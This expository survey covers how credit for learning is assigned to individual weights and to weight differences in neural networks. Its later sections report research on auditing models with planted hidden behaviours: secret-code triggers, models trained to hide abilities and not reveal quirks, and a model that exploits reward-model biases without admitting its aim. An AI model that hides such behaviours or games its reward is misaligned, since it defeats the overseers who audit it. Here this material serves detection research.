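When we say that moving one weight lowered the loss, we are comparing the actual loss with what it would have been if that weight had not moved. To make this comparison, we must also specify what happens to the other weights in the imagined case. They could keep their old values, take their new values, or be trained further to make up for the missing change.

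A network with two weights is enough to show why this matters. Its input is always 1, and it multiplies the weights:

output = w₁ · w₂

Suppose the target is 4, both weights start at 1, and training moves both to 2. With the loss ½(output − target)², the loss falls from 4.5 to 0. The table gives four ways to measure each weight's share.

| Test | Credit to w₁ | Credit to w₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
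| Move one weight to 2 and leave the other at 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Move both to 2, then return one to 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Move w₁ first, then w₂ | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Hold one weight at 1 and train the other to the end | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving either weight alone raises the output to 2 and lowers the loss from 4.5 to 2, a fall of 2.5. Once both have moved, returning either weight to 1 raises the loss from 0 to 2. Moving the weights one after the other gives credits that add up to the true fall, but the two weights swap credits if the order is reversed. In the last row, if w₂ stays at 1, training can still bring the loss to 0 by raising w₁ to 4. The reverse also works, so by that test neither weight needed to move.

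All four tests are reasonable, and they disagree because the weights multiply each other. The first move adds 1 to the output, while the second adds 2. Weights also multiply each other in any network with hidden units, because a weight entering a hidden unit affects the output only through the weights leaving it. In the earlier four-weight network, the falls from moving each weight alone added up to 0.421, but the actual fall was 0.358.

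Averaging over both orders would credit each weight with 2.25, a fair division that game theory calls the Shapley value. But 20 weights have more than 10¹⁸ possible orders, and the average does not predict what happens if one weight stays fixed while the others train.

### Rescaling and swapping

Now suppose the two weights start at (4, 0.25) instead of (1, 1). The output is still 1 and the gap is still −3, but the gradients are different:

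∂L/∂w₁ = −3 × 0.25 = −0.75

∂L/∂w₂ = −3 × 4 = −12

Under gradient descent, the predicted fall in the loss from each weight is proportional to the square of its gradient. At (1, 1), both gradients are −3, so each weight gets half the credit. At (4, 0.25), the squared gradients are 0.5625 and 144, so the second weight gets 99.6%. Yet the network gives the same output at both starting points, so no test of its answers could distinguish them.

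Networks with ReLU units allow this rescaling at every hidden unit. Multiplying the weights and bias entering a unit by 4 makes its output four times larger, and dividing the weights leaving it by 4 cancels the change. In the four-weight network, w₁ and v₁ could be 2 and 0.25 instead of 0.5 and 1, with the same output for every input. Switching to Adam does not solve the problem. Its first step moves both weights equally far, so each weight's credit is proportional to the size of its gradient, and the second weight still gets 94%.

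Hidden units can also swap places without changing the network's output. In the four-weight network, this means exchanging w₁ with w₂ and v₁ with v₂. A layer of 100 hidden units has about 10¹⁵⁸ equivalent arrangements. Different weights can therefore play the same role in training runs with different random starts, so a finding about a weight in one run may not hold for the weight in the same position in another. Within a single run, each weight keeps its position, so we can still follow its history.

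### Loss Change Allocation

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, followed every weight in this way through whole training runs. Their method, Loss Change Allocation, divides the change in the loss with an integral along the path the weights took:

L(end) − L(start) = Σᵢ ∫ (∂L/∂wᵢ) dwᵢ

Over a very short stretch of the path, a weight's share is its gradient multiplied by its movement. If a weight rises while its gradient is negative, its share is negative, and Lan and colleagues count it as helping. A weight hurts if it moves in the direction that raises the error, for instance because of a noisy batch or momentum. A weight gets no credit if it stays still or if its gradient is zero.

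Because the gradient changes during each update, Lan and colleagues compute it at the beginning, middle and end of the step and average the three values with weights of 1, 4 and 1. If the two weights in the example above move together in a straight line from 1 to 2, the gradient for each is −3 at the beginning, −2.625 in the middle and 0 at the end. The weighted average is

(−3 + 4 × (−2.625) + 0) / 6 = −2.25

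Each weight gets a credit of 2.25, and the total is exactly 4.5. The starting gradient alone would have predicted a fall of 6. This correction matters even more in real training. For a ResNet (a network in which shortcuts carry activities past some layers) trained on small photographs, using only the first gradient overstated the total fall by about 1,190%, while the three-point method had an error of 0.03%.

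The batches determine how the weights move, but Lan and colleagues measure the effect on the loss over the whole training set. This requires extra passes through all the data at every update, so they studied only small image classifiers, with 84,000 to 1.4 million weights.

At a typical step, only 50–58% of the weights that had any effect lowered the loss, while the rest raised it. No special group of weights was responsible for most of the decrease. Over a whole run, a typical weight lowered the loss about half the time. In the ResNet, weights reversed direction every 6.7 updates on average, and their gradients changed sign every 9.5.

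Plots of individual weights showed that one reason for this is the back-and-forth movement described earlier. A weight's movement lowers the error as it approaches the bottom of a valley, raises it when momentum carries the weight past, and lowers it again on the way back, so the weight's credits can largely cancel.

Different layers also tended to make progress at the same time. For each layer of a three-layer digit classifier, Lan and colleagues picked out the 20 training steps at which that layer contributed most to lowering the loss, compared with the steps just before and after. Twelve of these steps were the same for all three layers, far more than expected by chance. These results come from small networks in 2019 and may not hold for today's language models.

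### Exact credit and the effect of freezing

The shares in Loss Change Allocation always add up to the change in the loss, but how they are divided depends on the path. In the two-weight example, moving along a straight line gives each weight 2.25, while moving w₁ first gives 2.5 and 2. The method gives an exact account of the path training took but does not predict what would have happened if one weight had stayed still.

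Lan and colleagues' own experiments illustrate the difference. When they added up the credits within each layer of the ResNet, the first and last layers hurt on balance in ten training runs. If these credits predicted the effect of freezing a layer, holding either one at its starting weights should have improved training. The results were mixed:

- Freezing the first layer removed its harmful contribution, but the other layers then helped less, and the loss was no better overall.
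- Freezing the last layer lowered the loss on both the training and the test data.
- In another network, AllCNN, the last layer also hurt on balance, but freezing it made the training loss worse.

Lan and colleagues suspected that the ResNet's last layer was reacting too late to movements in the other layers. Momentum of 0.9 makes an update rely on information that is nine steps old on average. When they lowered the momentum for the last layer alone, that layer went from raising the error to reducing it, and the change was almost proportional to the reduction in delay. But the layers next to it began to raise the error. This suggests that the harm came from the timing between layers rather than from particular weights in the last one.

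*ROOTS* (Jin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) builds the missing comparison into its definition of credit. The credit for a group of weights is the largest fall in the loss that one step could achieve with all the weights free to move, minus the largest fall possible if that group stays still while the others adjust. This is like the last row of the earlier table, but limited to a single step. To make the calculation practical, the paper approximates the loss by a quadratic curve and lets the other weights change how far they move but not in which direction.

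Jin and colleagues calculate this credit for blocks of channels, which are sets of hidden units that apply the same filter across an image, and use it to decide where a growing network should get more channels. On one image benchmark, a ResNet grown this way reached 67.4% accuracy, compared with 66.2% for the standard design and 66.4% when the new channels went to randomly chosen blocks. This modest gain suggests that credit can usefully guide decisions about groups of weights, even if it is hard to interpret for a single weight.

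### Credit for directions

Weights can also be grouped by how they move. Lan and colleagues found that weights entering the same hidden unit tend to gain credit at similar times. In the two-weight example, both weights rise by the same amount, so all the movement lies along the direction (1, 1). That direction gets the full credit of 4.5, and (1, −1), in which one weight rises as the other falls, gets none. Because the weights move along only one direction, there is no order of movement to choose.

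Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, use this idea in a method called POLCA (Projection-Oriented Loss Change Allocation). If b is a direction of length 1, x is one example and Δw is the movement of all the weights, then

credit(b, x) ≈ (b · ∇L(x)) × (b · Δw)

The first factor is the rate at which the loss on x changes along b, and the second is how far the weights moved along b. POLCA adds a correction for curvature. Measuring each example separately reveals interference between examples that an average would hide.

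The method works as follows:

1. At regular points during training, find the direction in which the loss curves most steeply, leaving out directions already found.
2. Discard any direction along which the average loss rose over the run, since it probably reflects oscillation.
3. For each remaining direction, add up the credit on every example over time, which gives one curve per example.
4. Group the examples whose curves have similar shapes.

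Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a small language model with about 9 million weights, which they trained to add three-digit numbers. In 347 + 285, for example, the last digits add to 12, so a 1 carries into the tens. When they grouped the answers' digits by their ordinary loss curves, the groups reflected the digits' positions, such as tens and hundreds, but not whether the digits needed a carry.

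The table compares several ways of grouping the examples. The middle column gives the highest share of carrying examples in any one group. The last column gives the share of groups that improved suddenly after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off.

| What the grouping used | Highest share of carries | Groups with a late sudden improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
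| Credit to single weights | 79% | 2% |
| Credit to random directions | 90% | 3% |
| Credit to steeply curved directions (POLCA) | 97% | 36% |

Random directions did better than single weights and nearly as well as POLCA at isolating carries. Much of POLCA's advantage over single weights may therefore come from combining many weights, whichever combination is used. The choice of direction mattered more for finding late improvements. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to single weights, because Kangaslahti and colleagues tested only the 50 that were largest at the end of training.

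In a 40-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia, POLCA found groups of examples with shared grammar, such as places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Researchers have so far applied the method only to small models, partly because finding the steep directions takes a lot of computation. The groups show only that certain examples improved together as the weights moved along a direction. To test whether this movement produced the ability to carry, an experimenter could reverse the movement and check whether carrying failed while other additions still worked.

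### Super weights

A few individual weights are essential to some trained language models, though credit for learning may be spread widely. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of the roughly 7 billion weights in Llama-7B to zero. The model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. When they instead removed 7,000 other unusually large weights, including some larger than this one, accuracy fell only to 69.2%.

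They named such weights super weights and found at most six in each model they examined. The one in Llama-7B multiplies an activity that is already large, producing an enormous one. Shortcuts between layers then carry this activity through the rest of the network at the same size and position, whatever the prompt. The super weight also lowers the probability of common words such as "the". Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81.4% probability. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the enormous activity recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

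This shows that the finished model depends on the weight, but not how much of the fall in the loss came from training it. Removing a weight sets it to zero rather than returning it to its value before training. Setting either weight to zero in the trained two-weight network makes the output 0 and the loss 8. The two removals add up to 16, although training lowered the loss by only 4.5.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) confirmed the damage in five models using the positions Yu and colleagues published. In OLMo-1B, removing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to almost 48,000. In five other models, they removed the two largest weights in the same type of layer and saw almost no effect. They conclude that not all models have super weights. But Yu and colleagues had searched for unusually large activities, not simply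 large weights, so those five models might still have super weights elsewhere.

Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether the weights a model depends on most are good ones to train. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B on multiple-choice science questions, where guessing gives about 25% accuracy.

| Weights trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 60.7% |
| The 100 largest weights | 25.3% |
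| The 4,096 largest weights | 26.3% |
| 4,096 random weights in the layers where super weights occur | 64.2% |
| LoRA on other layers | 66.9% |

The groups of 100 and 4,096 contain far more weights than the two whose removal wrecks the model. Training these groups reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, while training randomly chosen weights improved it. LoRA did better still without directly changing the layers that contain the super weights. So in this case, none of the improvement from fine-tuning came from changes to those weights.

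Subramanian and colleagues argue that changing such weights alone breaks their relationship with the weights around them. Part of the damage could also be due to the step size. Every run used the same learning rate, and more than a third of the large weights moved by over 10% of their original values. The result with random weights comes from a single run.

### Training only a few numbers

If fine-tuning changed only a few weights, working out what each one did might be easier. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning left 70–95% of weights effectively unchanged across ten models and seven training methods (including DPO, which the paper counts as reinforcement learning). Training only the weights that changed recovered the test accuracy of full fine-tuning and produced almost the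 same model.

This is good evidence that the remaining weights did not need to move. But 5% of a model with 7 billion weights is 350 million weights. The changes also covered nearly all of the model's weight matrices, and within most matrices they could not be reduced to a few simple patterns. The finding therefore narrows down where the learning took place, but it doesn't show what any one weight contributed.

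Other experiments train far fewer numbers. Subramanian and colleagues cite 2026 work by Morris and co-workers in which a language model improved at mathematical reasoning after training only 13 numbers. Each number controls a fixed pattern of changes across a whole layer, so adjusting one changes many weights together. Subramanian and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which training just 200 numbers along random directions achieved 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning at recognising paraphrases. If random directions work, the success of a small update is weak evidence that its particular weights were special.

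Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, propose an explanation for why so few numbers are enough. They kept the original weights fixed and trained one list of numbers per layer, which the model adds to that layer's activities for every input. Over 17 tasks and 18 language models, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, while LoRA reached 74.5%. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, their method trained about 40,000 numbers, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA.

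The added numbers are the same for every input, so any difference between the model's answers to two questions must come from the original model's computation. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the ability it needed, and that fine-tuning put it in a state where it could use that ability. On this view, a small change can cause a large fall in error, but much of the credit for the correct answers belongs to weights that fine-tuning never changed.

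They also split LoRA's effect into a part shared by all inputs and a part that varied with the input. Keeping only the shared part preserved 85% of the improvement on average, but removing it still left 61%. These shares add up to 146% because either part alone can produce much of the same improvement. Two other ways of removing the shared part left 84% and 75%. As in the two-weight example, the credit each part gets depends on how it is tested.

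The shared part preserved less (74%) when the task was an arbitrary letter cipher or lookup table. The original model could not have contained these rules, so fine-tuning had to add them.

### Random changes to the weights

Even changing the weights without using a gradient can improve a trained language model. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random numbers to all the weights of pretrained models. Some of the altered models did better than the original on a given task, and the proportion grew with model size. Changes that helped with one task often made the model worse at others.

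Gan and Isola turned this into a training method called RandOpt. It tries up to 5,000 random alterations and keeps the 50 that score best on a small set of examples. These 50 models then vote on each answer. On tasks such as mathematics and programming, RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning given the same training computation, although in many of those comparisons the reinforcement-learned model gave only one answer. Part of the improvement came from better formatting. On one set of school mathematics problems, fixing the format of already correct answers contributed 19.0 percentage points of the final accuracy, and correcting wrong answers contributed 12.3.

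If many unrelated sets of changes can produce the same gain, finding one of them does not show that its individual changes were necessary. The result applies only to models that are already well trained. RandOpt achieved almost nothing when started from an untrained network, so random changes cannot replace the long training that first lowers the loss.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, question whether the gains depend on the weights at all. They used the Countdown task, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. Altering all the weights of a 7-billion-weight model and voting raised accuracy from 66.6% to 90.8%. Altering just one component of the model's first block of layers recovered at least 85% of that gain, whichever they chose.

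They then left every weight unchanged and instead gave each voter its own random list of numbers to add to the model's logits at every token. Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 63.3% to 81.3%. Random changes to the weights reached 74.7% with the same number of attempts, and 80.7% with five times as many.

Voting seems to account for most of the improvement in this model. Dufour and colleagues let the original model answer each question several times with some randomness and took the most common answer, without changing any weights or selecting any voters. This reached 92.1% on Countdown, slightly more than the 91.7% from altering the weights 5,000 times. Averaging the weights of selected altered models into a single model gave an accuracy of only 68.4%. In weaker models, selecting good voters still mattered. Dufour and colleagues do not rule out that useful alterations lie close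 to the trained weights, but the gains they reproduced do not require such alterations.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Researchers also try to locate facts in a trained model so they can correct them. One method, causal tracing, starts with a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". Researchers add noise to the representation of "Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer predicts "Paris", then restore the original activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings "Paris" back, that layer seems to carry the fact.

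*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that how well editing a layer's weights changed a fact was essentially unrelated to whether causal tracing had located the fact in that layer. Two editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, could change facts by editing layers 4–9, even when tracing had located those facts in other layers. The result held across several models, datasets, editing methods and ways of locating facts.

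The two-weight network shows how this can happen. Suppose both weights are 2 and we want to change the output from 4 to 6. Raising either weight to 3 works, regardless of which one contributed more to the original output. In a language model, an edit in one layer can likewise change or override information from another layer.

Hase and co-workers still consider causal tracing useful for studying how models store facts. Their result is about using it to choose which layer to edit. To choose a layer, an engineer would need to try edits in several layers and check which edit changes the intended fact without disturbing other facts.

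## Can the difference between the weights before and after training be read?

A change in one weight is hard to interpret alone, because its effect depends on the other weights. Subtracting all the weights before training from all the weights after it keeps the whole change together. The result, the weight difference, is the sum of all the updates:

Δ = w(after) − w(before) = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T

where u₁ is the first update and u_T the last. For a model with 7 billion weights, Δ is a list of 7 billion numbers. Most research looks at the difference made by fine-tuning, because researchers can fine-tune one model in thousands of ways and know what they taught it each time.

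The sum leaves out how training reached its end point. The oscillating weight described earlier travelled a distance of 28 in 100 updates but finished where it began, so it contributes zero to Δ. The sum also leaves out the order of the updates. In the network whose output is w₁ · w₂, the difference is (1, 1) whether w₁ or w₂ moved from 1 to 2 first. Different training data can also produce the same difference. In the earlier linear model, one update on the input (1, 1) added 0.1 to both weights. Two separate updates on (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with the same gap, would together do the same.

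A difference also means little without the starting weights. A network that computes w₁ · w₂ outputs 1 when its weights are (1, 1) and also when they are (−1, −1). Adding (1, 1) to the weights raises the output to 4 in the first case and lowers it to 0 in the second.

### Adding and subtracting differences

Researchers can use a weight difference without understanding it. In 2023 Ilharco and co-workers fine-tuned copies of one model on separate tasks and treated the difference between each copy's weights and the original weights as a "task vector". Adding two of these vectors to the original weights often gives a model that can do both tasks, and subtracting one weakens the model's ability at that task.

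Adding task vectors combines their effects predictably to the extent that the network's output changes in proportion to the weights. If the output is w₁ · w₂ and the weights start at (1, 1), adding either (0.1, 0) or (0, 0.1) raises the output by 0.1. Adding both raises it by 0.21, close to the expected 0.2. With the larger vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), each raises the output by 1, but adding both raises it by 3 instead of 2. The effects of combining task vectors are therefore only partly predictable, so engineers usually scale the vectors and test the result.

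### Where the difference is large

The simplest way to examine the difference is to measure how much of it lies in each part of the network. Researchers often square the change in each weight and add up the squares, a total they call the energy. If one weight changes by 0.3 and another by 0.1, the first accounts for 90% of their combined energy.

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, used this measure on a tutoring model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B with LoRA to plan five learning activities for a student, making five choices per activity and describing each choice. Every target repeated the same choices in all five activities, and the descriptions came from a bank of 100 stock phrases. Between 75% and 93% of the difference's energy was in the output layer, which turns the last hidden activations into logits. The layer's size does not explain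 this, because the average change per weight was 18 to 30 times larger there than in any of the model's 64 blocks.

The model's answers are consistent with this, since 748 of its 750 descriptions for 30 students from the training set were copied word for word from the phrase bank. When the researchers trained on more varied targets, which corrected one kind of choice and left the rest as the original tutor wrote them, the output layer's share was 41–80%. They conclude that the repetitive targets mostly changed the model's final step, while varied ones required more change inside it. But they trained each version only once, so some of the variation could be due to chance.

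The differences also had a readable structure. LoRA represents the change to each layer as a product of two smaller matrices, one that detects patterns in the incoming activity and one that sets how the layer's output changes in response. In the output layer, the repetitive and varied versions shared about half of their output patterns but only 3.3% of their input patterns, so they changed the logits in partly similar ways in response to almost entirely different activity.

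However, energy is an unreliable guide to importance. Training can take the two-weight network from (1, 1) to (2, 2) or from (4, 0.25) to (8, 0.5). The outputs before training are the same in both cases, and so are the outputs after training, but the first weight has 50% of the energy in the first case and 99.6% in the second. To find out what a part of the difference does, researchers have to remove it and test the network. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz propose this test as the next step.

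### Undoing and keeping parts

There are two ways to run such a test. Reversion returns some of the weights to their values before fine-tuning and leaves the rest of the changes in place. Retention keeps the changes to those weights and undoes all the others. Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, compare the two on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If A is accuracy, they measure

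cost of reversion = A(fine-tuned) − A(part undone)

recovery = [A(only this part kept) − A(original)] / [A(fine-tuned) − A(original)]

Liao and colleagues fine-tuned the last six blocks of CLIP's image network to recognise 13 patterns in financial charts, which raised accuracy from 13.6% to 98.5%. They then tested two groups of weights. The value-output weights determine what information attention copies between parts of an image, and the MLP weights process each part separately. Keeping only the value-output changes gave 82.2% accuracy, or 81% of the gain from fine-tuning. Undoing those changes left accuracy at 98.5%, so their effect was not visible from that test alone.

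They found the same contrast, in varying strength, on other image collections.

| Images | Cost of undoing value-output changes (points) | Recovery from value-output changes alone | Cost of undoing MLP changes (points) | Recovery from MLP changes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 0.0 | 81% | 1.4 | 99% |
| Flowers | 1.5 | 55% | 5.0 | 86% |
| Satellite photographs | 1.0 | 87% | 2.4 | 96% |
| Aircraft | 6.1 | 43% | 12.7 | 68% |
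| Flowers, smaller model | 3.0 | 44% | 12.4 | 81% |

The two tests can disagree because either group of changes may be enough to produce the right answer. Suppose the correct answer's logit starts 1 below its strongest rival, and each group of changes raises it by 2. With both groups, the correct answer leads by 3. If we undo either group (reversion), it still leads by 1, so neither group seems to matter. If we keep only one group (retention), it also leads by 1, so each group seems to account for the whole improvement. The tests disagree in the opposite way if each group raises the logit by only 0.75, because then both groups are necessary and neither is enough.

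Accuracy captures only part of this because it measures only whether the correct answer is ahead. On the charts, undoing the value-output changes left accuracy the same but cut the correct answer's average lead from 7.6 to 6.1. The lead fell on all five sets of images, so the changes contributed even where accuracy did not change.

Liao and colleagues also checked whether any equally large set of changes would do as well. They kept the changes in ten random selections of weights, each matching the number of value-output weights in each layer but not their energy. On the charts, the random selections recovered about 56% of the improvement in the loss, compared with 75% for the value-output weights. On the aircraft, the figures were 28% and 50%. The choice of weights clearly mattered, but the random selections recovered enough to suggest that fine-tuning had spread the improvement widely.

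The researchers then tried to describe the changes in words. For each attention head (a unit within an attention layer), they took the two strongest directions in the value-output difference and searched a dictionary for text that CLIP represents in a similar way. After training on the charts, 41 of 96 heads matched financial terms. When they repeated the training with the same images but generic text labels, the loss again fell sharply, from 0.527 to 0.037, but no head matched. A network can therefore learn a task without leaving a difference in its weights that this dictionary can describe.

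The directions that Liao and colleagues matched to words had some effect on behaviour. When they removed these directions from the model with only its value-output changes, recovery fell by more than when they removed random directions. The difference was 37 percentage points on the charts, 74 on the satellite photographs and 8 on the flowers with the larger model. The edits also removed some of the original weights' contribution along the same directions, so the figures do not measure the fine-tuning changes alone.

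### Comparing internal activity

Researchers can run both versions of a model on the same text and compare their internal activity instead of reading the weights. They call this model diffing. One method, the crosscoder, learns a shared dictionary of features for the two versions, which researchers search for features that only one version uses.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that a much simpler comparison is often enough. Their method works as follows:

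1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. At each of the first five tokens, subtract the original model's activity in the middle layer from the fine-tuned model's, and average over the passages.
3. Insert the average into a model's calculation on a neutral prompt and see which tokens it predicts.
4. Add a scaled-up copy of the average to the fine-tuned model's activity while it writes, and see what the text is about.

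They tried this on 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes. One had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers, through the subliminal learning described earlier. The lists contained no words about animals, but "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the model's top predictions in step 3. When they added the average and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model produced one about cat coffee.

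Minder and colleagues gave these results to another language model, GPT-5, which could also ask both versions of each model five questions. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. When it could ask 50 questions but didn't have the activity differences, it identified the purpose for 39%.

They attribute such clear traces to a kind of overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by shifting its activity towards baking whatever the input is about. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activity along the average difference with the original model's activity. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models. The loss on ordinary text fell in two of them, which suggests that the shift had been making those models worse at predicting other text.

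The traces were weaker when the training data was more varied. Adding one ordinary passage for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened them considerably, and with equal amounts of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the topic. General chat training left few traces or none. So the method works well on models that researchers build for experiments, but Minder and colleagues warn that these may not be representative of models that companies train on varied data.

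### Training a model to describe the difference

Fine-tuned models can sometimes describe what they have learned without being trained to do so. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on examples such as risky economic choices. The examples never described the pattern, but the models could often state it when asked. Several groups have since trained models to do this more reliably.

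Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They first made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of one model, each trained to bring up a particular topic only when a message started with a secret code number. One version compared language models to basketball stars when the message started with its code, and otherwise answered normally.

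Goel and colleagues then trained one adapter, a set of additional LoRA weight changes, on 4,660 of these versions. The training loss is

L(A) = average over i of −ln p(yᵢ | q, w₀ + Δᵢ + A)

where w₀ is the original model's weights, Δᵢ is one of the differences, A is the adapter, q is the question "What topic were you trained on?" and yᵢ is the correct topic. Training changes only A. Because the same adapter has to work with thousands of differences, it can't simply store one answer.

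On the 100 held-out versions of a small Qwen3 model, the adapter's answers scored 4.76 out of 5, as judged by another language model. Asking the fine-tuned models directly, without the trigger, scored 1.21. Asking them 20 ordinary questions and having a second model guess the topic scored 1.38. The adapter also scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character, which had not appeared in its training.

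The method also had clear limits. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to produce headlines from 8,760 weight differences, each from 100 news stories about one event. It scored 4.22 on new events. But the topic adapter scored only 1.25 on headlines and the headline adapter 1.22 on topics, about the same as using no adapter. When they trained an adapter to name the secret codes, it got none of the 100 right. They suggest that naming a topic may only require triggering the hidden behaviour, whereas finding a code means working backwards from the part of the network that detects it to an input that would activate that part.

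In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to larger models and eight kinds of planted behaviour, from harmless quirks to deliberately hiding an ability. They also added a stage of preference training (DPO) that favours accurate reports over invented ones. They tested their adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that their makers had trained them not to reveal. An investigating program given the adapter identified the behaviour within ten guesses in 59% of cases, compared with 53% using the next-best tool.

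Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the program that scores answers during reinforcement learning. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of its 52 planted behaviours, compared with two without it. It never mentioned their shared aim of getting high scores from the reward model. The adapter also often made models report behaviours from its training set that they did not have.

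### Harder tests

Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, used a more general question that gave no hint of the topic. They trained a complete copy of Qwen3-14B, called the Reader, on 8,592 weight differences that each taught a fact and 8,592 that each taught a behaviour. They added each difference to the Reader's weights, asked a question such as what had just changed, and trained the Reader to state the fact or behaviour. They included only facts that the original model got wrong before the update and right after it, so if the Reader failed to state a fact, it could not be because the original model had never learned it.

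They also added two controls to discourage invented answers. Sometimes the difference was zero or random noise, and the correct response was that there was nothing to report.

The Reader then generated 100 answers for each of 200 new differences. At least one answer was fully correct for 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviours. Even these figures overstate how useful the Reader is in practice, because someone who did not know the fact could not tell which of the hundred answers was correct.

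A more sensitive test showed that the Reader was still using some information specific to the difference it was given. Chen and colleagues measured its loss on the correct description, first with the matching difference and then with one for another item of the same type. The loss was 0.126 per token lower with the matching difference, which makes each token of the correct description about 13% more probable on average. This is a weak signal for writing a whole description.

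In all these studies, the researchers chose a behaviour and then trained it into a model. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) looked at side effects instead in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned models that other people had made for their own purposes. They used 1,523 test prompts in 13 categories, such as violence and fraud, to measure whether each model had become more or less likely than the original to help with harmful requests. They then trained adapters to report the change.

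The table shows how often several methods gave the correct label ("safer", "unchanged" or "riskier") for models and categories that were not in their training data. The probe is a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity. The delta-aware adapter, which Yoshida and colleagues designed, processes the output of the original weights separately from the output of the fine-tuning changes.

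| Method | Qwen3-14B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the commonest label from training | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Probe | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Standard introspection adapter | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| Delta-aware adapter | 56.3% | 51.9% |

Only the delta-aware adapter was more accurate than the fixed answer, and only barely on Gemma. Accuracy is somewhat unfair to the other methods, because the fixed answer can score well without ever detecting a rarer change. Every trained method beat the fixed answer on a score that weights the three labels equally. But on familiar models with new categories, the probe scored higher on average than either adapter. Yoshida and colleagues accept that these results don't establish a clear practical advantage for adapters at classification. Unlike a probe, an adapter can also write a report, and both kinds of adapter wrote better reports than the fine-tuned models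 did on their own.

### Why the results differ so much

Goel and colleagues' score of 4.76 out of 5 and Chen and colleagues' 2% come from very different tests. In Goel and colleagues' test, every weight difference contained one topic, and the researchers created the test differences in the same way as the training ones. The single topic may have helped because, as the work of Minder and colleagues suggests, a topic shared by all the training examples leaves a strong, constant trace. The downloaded models of Yoshida and colleagues had learned many things at once, and the changes in safety were often by-products.

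The question also matters, because "What topic were you trained on?" implies that there is a topic, and the adapter had been trained on thousands of example topics. The Reader had to distinguish between a fact, a behaviour and nothing, and its answers had to be more precise. A topic such as basketball is a single word or phrase, but the judge accepted a fact only if the answer included its subject, the relation, the value and any necessary conditions.

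All these methods also depend on shared starting weights, because the weight in a given position can play different roles in networks that started from different random weights. Each study used its adapter or Reader only on differences from the model it was built for, so a given entry always referred to the same connection. An adapter trained on one model's differences therefore can't be expected to read another model's.

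### From a description to a cause

Subtracting the whole difference restores the original network, so the difference as a whole must cause the behaviour that fine-tuning added. We can learn what that behaviour is from a correct description, but not which part of the difference produces it.

The adapters may not be reading the weights directly. The researchers add Δ to the model instead of giving it to the adapter as a list of numbers. This changes the model's internal activity, and the adapter might work from that activity alone. Goel and colleagues leave this open. Shenoy and colleagues found that a very small adapter, which changes one layer along a single direction, achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance on Qwen3-14B. They conclude that the fine-tuned model already contains the information in an accessible form, and that the adapter mainly causes the model to output it.

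Yoshida and colleagues swapped activity between pairs of models, one that had become safer and one that had become riskier. The swaps that did most to change the answer from "safer" to "riskier", or the reverse, were in the output of the original weights in the late MLP layers. Fine-tuning had changed the activity reaching those weights but not the weights themselves. So fine-tuning can alter one part of the network while a different part forms the report.

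A description also can't show which training examples caused the difference, because different sets of examples can add up to the same one. A correct answer about one behaviour doesn't rule out others, as with the model that had 52 planted behaviours.

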